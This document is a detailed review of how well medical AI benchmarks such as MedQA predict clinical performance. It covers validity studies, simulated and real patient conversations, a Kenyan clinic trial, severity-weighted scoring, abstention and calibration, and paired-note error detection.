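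Newer benchmarks have gaps too. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 health questions from members of the public in six benchmarks. Of these, 5.5% were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. For preventive care, the figures were 2.7% and 23%. Only 110 questions, or 0.6%, contained text copied directly from a medical record.

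Checking new symptoms accounts for 24% of the benchmarks' questions, and new problems account for 24% of visits, so Rajkomar and colleagues go too far in calling the mix of questions "effectively inverted" compared with real care. Visits are also an imperfect standard, because people may ask a chatbot about different things than they ask a doctor. The study shows that a good average on these benchmarks is very little evidence of how models perform on the missing topics, but it doesn't show that they perform worse on them.

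### Kim and Yoon's comparison of 168 studies

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) used published results to study criterion validity. They found 168 studies from January 2023 to January 2025 that had tested at least three language models on a clinical task. These studies contained 702 results for 85 models. Kim and Yoon also collected the models' scores on MedQA and 14 other benchmarks, and calculated how well those scores predicted the models' ranking on each clinical task.

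MedQA had the highest average rank correlation, 0.59. Kendall's tau, which was also reported, is easier to apply to a choice between two models. If there are no ties, a tau of *t* means that two rankings put a share (1 + *t*)/2 of all pairs in the same order. MedQA's tau was 0.52, so the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

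The correlation varied greatly with the kind of task and the source of the material.

| Clinical tasks | Number of tasks | Correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| **By kind of work** | | |
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information | 13 | 0.28 |
| **By source** | | |
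| Specialist board exams | 19 | 0.76 |
| Quizzes | 20 | 0.66 |
| Patients' frequent questions | 8 | 0.58 |
| Case vignettes | 34 | 0.54 |
| Other | 13 | 0.36 |

For extracting information from text, tau was only 0.20, so the model with the higher MedQA score was also the better extractor in just 60% of pairs. A hospital choosing a model to fill in database fields would learn little from MedQA scores. This fits the finding by Spaanderman and colleagues that medically specialised models were no better than general ones at reading pathology reports.

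Kim and Yoon describe the clinical results as "real-world", but many of them came from other exams. Multiple-choice questions produced 66% of the 702 results. Board exams and quizzes produced 39%, and a strong correlation between MedQA and board exam scores mainly shows that one exam predicts another. Some case vignettes were based on real patient data, but others used published case reports or patients invented by language models.

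Weighted by the number of tasks, the correlations by source in the table average 0.59, the same as the published figure. Without the board exams and quizzes, the average falls to about 0.50. The multiple-choice format seems to matter less, since MedQA's correlation was 0.60 with multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 with tasks that experts rated.

Each of these averages combines very coarse rank correlations. A typical task had results for three or four models, and with three models and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The five treatment tasks are therefore too few to show that MedQA predicts treatment especially well. Also, 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. When they tested this method on known scores that they had hidden, the estimates were off by about two points on average, which is a small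 error when models differ by 20 points but a large one when their scores are close.

In the same paper, Kim and Yoon estimate that GPT-4 and GPT-4o often did better than doctors across these tasks. Because the studies had tested different combinations of models, they used a statistical model that adjusted for task type, source and evaluation method. But the adjustment can't make up for missing evidence about patients. So many of the tasks were exams and quizzes that the estimate mostly compares how well models and doctors answer questions. Kim and Yoon also estimate that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, performs above the human pass mark, but they treat this result as highly uncertain.

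### Agreement between benchmarks

Kim and Yoon also compared the benchmarks with one another, and MedQA showed poor discriminant validity. Its rank correlation averaged 0.81 with eight other medical tests and 0.87 with six general tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. Excluding PubMedQA, which is closer to a reading test, raises the medical average to 0.85, still below the general one. MedQA and MedMCQA, a set of Indian exam questions, rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95, so a high score on both is hardly more informative than a high score on one.

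Scores on the general tests also predicted the clinical results. The correlation was 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test, only slightly below MedQA's 0.59. Solving school mathematics problems is not a clinical skill, so the more likely explanation is that stronger models tend to do better at everything, and any reasonably hard test will identify them.

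Some models are stronger partly because they are larger. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers try to extract separate abilities from benchmark scores, the main ability they find is often little more than a proxy for parameter count. MedQA may measure medical knowledge well, but comparing large models with small ones cannot show this, because larger models usually learn more medicine and more mathematics at the same time. A better test would compare models of the same size trained on different amounts of medical text.

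Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found the same pattern in a wider range of tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of general abilities and safety. Model rankings agreed about as closely between knowledge tests and reasoning tests as between tests with the same stated subject. Two benchmarks that both used a language model as judge tended to agree more than two benchmarks on the same subject. Agreement with another test is therefore not enough to validate an exam, because the two can agree for reasons unrelated to the skill they are supposed to share.

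A weak or negative correlation is just as easy to overinterpret. *FDARxBench* (2026) includes questions that require a model to combine several passages from drug documents. Across ten models, scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores. This falls short of the paper's own threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.63 in either direction for ten models. The usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to 0.30, which includes zero. *FDARxBench* nevertheless calls the result "particularly telling" and suggests that MedQA rewards memorised knowledge.

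### Newer models on real laboratory reports

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems much newer than those in the two 2025 studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenEvidence, on three kinds of task, all in Chinese. The first was 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. The second was 852 short scenarios that stated the clinical question and gave the facts needed to answer it. The third was 365 complete laboratory reports from real patients, which still included irrelevant results, gave little background and stated no problem.

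For each open question, doctors listed the points a good answer should contain, and a language model checked the answers against that list. An answer scored zero if it contained any of the serious errors on a second list. The systems answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the guideline questions correctly, but they earned 29% to 66% of the points on the short scenarios and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports.

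The ranking changed as well. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Short scenarios (%) | Rank | Laboratory reports (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 65.8 | 1 | 37.4 | 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 45.3 | 2 | 25.2 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 44.8 | 3 | 21.3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 44.2 | 4 | 34.5 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 36.3 | 7 | 44.7 | 1 |

Across all ten systems, the rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to 0.73. A hospital that chose Qwen3.8-Max for its third place on the scenarios would have ended up with the second-worst system for interpreting laboratory reports. The guideline questions would not have helped it choose either, because at most seven questions separated the best system from the worst. MedQA is saturated, so it has the same problem when used to choose among leading models.

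On the laboratory reports, the systems found 77% of the relevant information but earned only 16% of the points for recommending what to do next. They earned 17% of the points for matching the findings to medical evidence, though that figure probably understates their ability. To get those points, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. Longer answers also scored higher, by about six percentage points per 1,000 extra characters in a test with two of the models. No doctors answered the same items, so it is unclear how good a score of 45% is.

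Models can score well on patient records, depending on the task. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 scored over 90% on EHRNoteQA, a set of questions drawn from electronic health records, while the version that Alaa and colleagues tested was right on 28% of their hospital records. Looking up something that a record states is probably much easier than working out what the patient has. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a test based on discharge summaries, all 23 models also scored lower on questions about the content when they had to write their own answers than when they could choose from options. A benchmark that predicts performance on one task using patient records may therefore not predict performance on another.

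### Choosing a result worth predicting

Validating an exam also requires a trustworthy way to score the clinical task. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. This is the study with OpenEvidence's involvement in which physicians preferred that company's tool. The physicians also compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and again rated OpenEvidence highest, though by a smaller margin. In the *Nature Medicine* study, where language models did the grading, OpenEvidence had trailed all three general models on HealthBench. The choice of doctors' queries therefore cannot fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. The grading method probably contributed, and differences in the versions of the systems tested may have too.

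Feng and colleagues also had three language models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. The rankings from GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers, had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings. The physicians did not agree closely with one another either. Their kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated, and 0.09 on how easily a reader could verify the answer. This disagreement limits how well any benchmark can predict physicians' ratings.

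General impressions of a model are an even weaker standard. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), evaluators' ratings of six models' diagnostic ability broadly followed the models' accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real cases. The paper reports that a smooth curve explained 97% of the variation in the ratings, but a flexible curve can fit almost any six points. And the ratings measure how capable the models seemed, which may differ from how often they were right.

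Some researchers want this kind of evidence to become a normal part of publishing a benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, includes an item on whether developers have shown that scores are related to clinical performance. Even a small clinical validation earns full marks on that item. Alaa and colleagues want each hospital to compare public benchmarks with its own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data would have to leave the hospital.

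A study of whether MedQA scores predict performance on real patient records would need a few dozen models with a wide range of scores, including several of similar size. Clinicians would have to choose records that present the same problem as the exam question, and remove the diagnosis and the plan. The models should answer without multiple-choice options, and the researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Doctors should also answer from the same records, because a model that gets half of them right may be doing badly or as well as anyone could with the information in the notes.

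## Using medical knowledge in conversations and clinical decisions

Hospital records, like exam vignettes, contain facts that someone has already obtained from the patient. In one vignette, a 55-year-old man in intensive care suddenly develops small blisters on his trunk and arms. He has had bowel surgery, followed by sepsis, fevers and respiratory failure. He is wrapped tightly in blankets. The blisters stay intact when touched lightly but break under firmer pressure. Together these details suggest miliaria crystallina, a harmless rash caused by trapped sweat.

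At the bedside, someone would have to gather these details. The man is unlikely to mention his blankets, and with respiratory failure he may not be able to speak. A doctor has to think of pressing on the blisters, and may want to swab one for a herpes virus because that infection could be dangerous in someone so ill. If the swab is positive, the doctor would have to abandon the first diagnosis. If it is negative, the nurses still have to understand that he needs cooling and not another drug. An exam question that asks only for the name of the rash tests none of these steps.

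### Exam cases turned into conversations

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tested how well models diagnose when they have to ask for the facts. They used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA-USMLE. One language model played the patient, using the case vignette to answer questions in everyday words. The model under test asked questions until it was confident of a diagnosis, and another model compared that diagnosis with the answer key. Medical experts checked a sample of the conversations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

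| Model | Vignette, four options | Conversation, four options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

Harvard Medical School announced that all four models did well on exam-style questions, which is hard to reconcile with LLaMA-2-7b's score of 39.5%. But every model did worse in conversation, and GPT-4's score fell by more than two thirds without the vignette and answer options.

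Johri and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining facts scattered over a conversation. To test this, they condensed each conversation into one paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. With answer options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%, so scattered facts seem to explain about four of the 19 points it lost. It probably lost the other 15 because important facts never came out, or came out too vaguely to be useful. Without options, condensing the conversation made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy, so missing information seems to have been the main problem there too.

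Some of that information may have been impossible to get. A patient can describe a rash but usually can't report a heart murmur or a sodium level, so a text conversation may provide less information than a doctor would get in person. The simulated patient may also have left out details that a real patient would have volunteered.

The models are also old. The paper gives the date of its GPT-4 version as 6 November 2024, but the journal accepted the paper a month before that, so the year was presumably 2023.

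In their 2025 review, Gong and colleagues cite GPT-4's drop as evidence of a wider gap between medical knowledge and practice. The drop is better evidence than their own comparison of knowledge tests with practice tests, because Johri and colleagues gave the same cases to the same models in both forms. Gong and colleagues also categorize tests loosely, counting a set of Swedish licensing-exam questions as a practice test. Their lowest practice score comes from DiagnosisArena, for which they found too little information to judge the quality of the methods. They also cite an earlier survey of 761 evaluations, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

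### Choosing tests and revising a diagnosis

MedQA does not account for the cost of ordering tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduces a more demanding benchmark, SDBench, based on published case conferences. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only when the solver asks for it. The solver decides which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to stop, and the benchmark tracks the total cost.

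The paper also presents MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that has a language model simulate a panel of doctors. It was four times as accurate as experienced physicians on these cases and spent less on tests. The same procedure raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports a smaller advantage, with the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

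These results are good evidence that models can choose tests when the software around them encourages it. But the Gatekeeper gives clear findings in reply to clear requests, and generates plausible results for tests that the original case did not mention. The results therefore don't show whether models can get useful answers from a frightened or confused patient.

Without such a system, models may recommend too many tests and referrals. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians.

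In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 teaching cases, giving them the information in stages. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis. They did worst at the start, when they had to select every condition worth considering, and often failed more than 80% of those questions.

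That figure overstates the problem, because a model got full credit only if it selected all the right conditions and no wrong ones. If a model independently judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, it gets the whole question right only 20% of the time. The models were also run with optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back the newer ones.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. No clinicians answered the questions, so the study can't support the claim about clinicians. Questions early in a case are also harder for anyone, since less is known about the patient. Still, a model that is good at final diagnoses may be of limited help to a doctor who has just met the patient and needs to know what to rule out.

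### Members of the public with a chatbot

These are all failures of the model itself, and a sufficiently realistic benchmark can detect them without involving people. Other failures appear only when someone uses the model, because the user may leave out a symptom, misunderstand the reply or ignore good advice.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) measured both kinds of failure in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary people with new symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with choices ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

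When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversations failed at two points. Many participants left relevant details out of their messages. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations, but participants often did not include it in their answers. The models usually offered several possibilities, and participants had no good way to tell which one fitted.

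Details are missing partly because the model didn't ask for them, as a good doctor would. A benchmark with simulated patients could reveal this failure, but not how often people overlook the right answer after seeing it. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict the failures they had seen with real people. Johri's conversations, in which another model plays the patient, may therefore be easier than real ones in some respects, even though the scores were low.

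Even a participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice would often have chosen the wrong level of care, because the models themselves often got it wrong. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, whereas a real patient can notice a new symptom during the conversation and has more reason to read the reply carefully. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but testing that properly requires new participants, which is much harder than rerunning MedQA on each new model.

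A newer system has done better with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro without further medical training. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. It kept running lists of possible diagnoses and missing information, and used them to choose its next question. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

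AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which plans came from AMIE found no significant difference between its diagnoses and those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners. The evaluators rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

This is encouraging evidence that a recent model can take a useful history. However, the clinicians received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so it may have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. The patients were also easier to interview than many. Each spoke English as their main language, used a computer and had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. It also had no comparison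 group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE helped patients.

### A reasoning model compared with physicians

The best-known evidence in the models' favour is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). Five of its six experiments used written cases and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The sixth used records from 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The full o1 model, GPT-4o and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

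| Stage | o1 (%) | Physician 1 (%) | Physician 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1 was right in nine more cases than the better physician. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two. The model's lead was larger when information was scarce, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can succeed only with a complete vignette. The records were real and unedited, so curated questions can't explain the result.

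But the records already contained what hospital staff had observed and asked. The physicians in the comparison also saw only text and could not examine the patient as they normally would. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that said the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis. Emergency doctors also have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge.

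Another result suggests caution in judging reasoning by how well it is written up. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect score for documenting its reasoning on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. Yet it did not include significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss than they did.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) described the model's abilities as superhuman in an earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The *Science* version drops the word and calls for trials in patient care. OpenAI has since replaced both o1 models. Rao and colleagues tested newer models, but they used different cases and did not compare the models with physicians.

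### Physicians working with a model

Brodeur and colleagues also compared o1-preview's results with those from earlier studies in which some physicians could use GPT-4. The table gives median scores out of 100.

| Who answered | Six diagnosis cases | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-4 alone | 92 | 42 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76 | 41 |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 74 | 34 |

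On the diagnosis cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone and barely above physicians without it. Since GPT-4 did better alone, most of the shortfall evidently came from how the physicians used it. They may have asked narrow questions or trusted their first impressions over its answers. On the management cases, which asked about next steps in care, physicians with GPT-4 only matched the model's own low score of 42, so the main limit was GPT-4 itself.

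The management scores for physicians come from a randomised trial of 92 practising physicians, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The participants did not have o1-preview, so it is unknown whether a model that scored 89 on its own would have helped them. There were also very few cases, and on the six diagnosis cases even o1-preview's lead over physicians with GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

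### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model in ordinary practice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and, typically, no senior doctor to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore, and a red alert marks advice that the officer must read before continuing.

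Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how much depended on when the tool gave feedback. An early version required officers to ask for feedback, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The developers then considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes a section of the notes. An exam score for GPT-4o does not measure the effect of these choices.

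The researchers, some of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers used the tool. But the tool also prompted officers to write fuller notes, and a reviewer may mistake an omission from the notes for an error in care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

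Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial that measured patient outcomes, published in summer 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others.

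The result reversed direction after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers. The raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics, because the two groups were spread unevenly across them. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

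Officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts this secondary result in its headline, but reports that short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

The trial provides direct evidence that help was lost because officers often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, though some officers may have had reasons that the notes did not record, such as a patient who could not afford a test. A benchmark of GPT-4o alone would have measured the quality of the advice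 but not how often officers fully followed it.

Better use of the alerts might still have had little effect on the main outcome. About 98% of patients without the tool had no treatment failure, so even perfect care could have prevented at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The tool could still matter greatly in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an infant's heart murmur and says that without AI Consult she would have missed the defect and sent the child home. The model could not have detected the murmur without her examination.

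Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, and much stronger models now exist. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki et al., 2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with models that included two later ones from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and o3, but it used written cases instead of clinic visits. A new trial could show whether more officers would follow better advice. It would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

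## Harmful errors that an average score hides

Serious harm is often too rare for a clinical trial to measure. A benchmark can easily test a model on hundreds of dangerous cases, but its scoring must record which errors are dangerous. Accuracy and F1 give every error the same weight. In MedQA, a model earns one point for recognising that a man with chest pain needs an immediate electric shock, and the same for naming the gene behind another man's ALS.

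### Two models with 95% accuracy

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients. Sixty have minor complaints that staff can treat on the spot, 30 need a same-day referral, and 10 are emergencies that need an immediate referral. Model A unnecessarily refers five of the patients with minor complaints to a doctor, and they lose an afternoon. Model B classifies five of the emergencies as minor. Each model is right about 95 patients, so both have an accuracy of 95%.

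A severity-weighted score separates them. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, gives the three levels of urgency weights of 1, 2 and 4:

S = Σ (weight × right answers at that level) / Σ (weight × patients at that level)

The maximum score here is 60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 160 points. Model A loses 5 points and model B loses 20. The table also shows the result with weights of 1, 8 and 24, which *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses for mild, moderate and severe harm.

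| Measure | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 95 |
| Weights 1, 2, 4 | 96.9 | 87.5 |
| Weights 1, 8, 24 | 99.1 | 77.8 |
| Emergencies recognised | 100 | 50 |

The gap more than doubles with the second set of weights. Choosing weights means deciding how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency, and reasonable doctors will disagree. Heavy weights also reward excessive caution. A program that refers everyone immediately is 10% accurate but scores 25% with the first weights and 44% with the second.

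Macro-F1 would also penalise model B, but only because emergencies are rare in this clinic. It would penalise a model just as much for missing a rare, harmless rash. Reporting the share of emergencies that a model recognises requires no weights, and this is probably the figure a clinic most needs.

Models with similar accuracy do differ in the severity of their errors, at least outside medicine. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 open models to 10,000 general questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within five percentage points of each other, but the spread of severity clearly differed.

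### No credit for "I do not know"

On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, and declining to answer earns nothing. A model that never declines will therefore get the best score it can. A different rule could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right would then expect

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. MedQA sets λ to 0, so any chance of being right justifies an answer.

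Like MedQA, most well-known tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential general evaluations and found only one that gave any, and it gave very little. Some medical tests now give uncertainty more weight. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), which tests how well models check proposed cancer treatments, bases 20% of its safety score on abstention. The largest share, 30%, depends on not approving a therapy that the evidence doesn't support.

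*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added an abstention option to questions from MedQA and AMBOSS. In some versions, a language model also removed facts that the answer depended on. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the altered questions they reviewed. The model compared with these judgements abstained on only 13% of the questions where it should have, and 71% of its abstentions were right.

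Machcha and colleagues take the 71% to mean that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time, so the figure is not evidence that the model chose suitable questions to abstain on. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and seven abstentions, which is too small to show much about that choice. The low rate of abstention is better supported. In the wider experiment, larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

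Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* that models had trouble identifying questions that nobody could answer from the information given. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of the same benchmark that includes GPT-5.5, argues that a model can be good at identifying such questions but bad at stating its confidence accurately, or the reverse.

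### Overconfident answers

A model that always answers could still help a doctor by indicating how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on each of 2,000 MedMCQA questions. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

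ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy, with 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest ECE, 0.060 (lower is better). A ranking by accuracy alone would put Gemini ahead of Claude, though Gemini's mistakes may be harder for a doctor to spot.

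A model that is always right but states 90% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A low ECE can also mislead. A model that is right 89% of the time and states 89% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. ChatGPT's stated confidence on CMeEE was similarly uninformative.

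Asking the same question several times is another way to find doubtful answers. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement between the answers revealed many errors in seven open models, but not errors that a model repeated every time. Med-Gemini's entropy measure has the same limit.

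### Telling a wrong note from its corrected twin

Hospitals might use a model to look for errors in clinical notes. Researchers often test this with pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. For example, one note might name the wrong microbe as the cause of an infection, while the other names the right one. The model reads each note separately and decides whether it contains an error.

In a set of 100 such pairs, a program that always answers "contains an error" flags all 100 wrong notes and all 100 correct ones. Its precision is 0.50 and its recall is 1.00, so

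F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 / 1.50 = 0.67

A program that tosses a coin for each note has an expected F1 of about 0.50, which is lower than the F1 of the program that never distinguishes two notes. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, the coin-tossing program gets 25% of pairs on average and the other program gets none.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) scored 15 open models this way on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen fell below 25%. The table shows five of the models alongside the two simple programs.

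| Model | Wrong notes flagged (%) | Correct notes cleared (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4 | 51.4 | 28.0 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0 | 73.5 | 25.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2 | 56.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Always "contains an error" | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The pair score, the share of pairs with both answers right, cannot exceed the lower of the first two columns. Flagging most notes therefore keeps a model's pair score low while raising its F1. On one English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores. On three of the four sets, no model ranked in the top three on both measures.

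Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on that English set. Its F1 was 0.66, about the same as Gemma 3-4B's, but it got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 5.5% for Gemma 3-4B.

A score below 25% doesn't mean that a model is worse than a coin at recognising errors. The two notes are nearly identical, so models tend to give both the same answer, which always makes one of them wrong. The first two columns allow a rough estimate of how often a model was wrong about both notes, because

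both right − both wrong = flagged + cleared − 100%

For Qwen 3-32B, the right side is about 21%, so the model was wrong about both notes in roughly 7% of pairs. It therefore gave the two notes different answers in about 35% of pairs, and both answers were right in about four fifths of those. The model does respond to the errors, but too weakly to be trusted to judge a single note.

Flagging most notes would cause problems in practice, where far fewer than half of all notes contain an error like the planted ones. If 50 of 1,000 notes contained one, a model with Gemma 3-4B's rates would flag about 47 of them, but also about 882 of the 950 correct notes, and staff would soon stop reading its warnings.

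Medical training helped here, unlike in the extraction tasks. MedGemma 27B got more than twice as many pairs right as Gemma 3-27B, and the medical model did better in four of five such comparisons. The models usually quoted the sentence containing the error, even when they also flagged the corrected version. But that sentence often states the diagnosis, so a model might quote it only because it is the most prominent.

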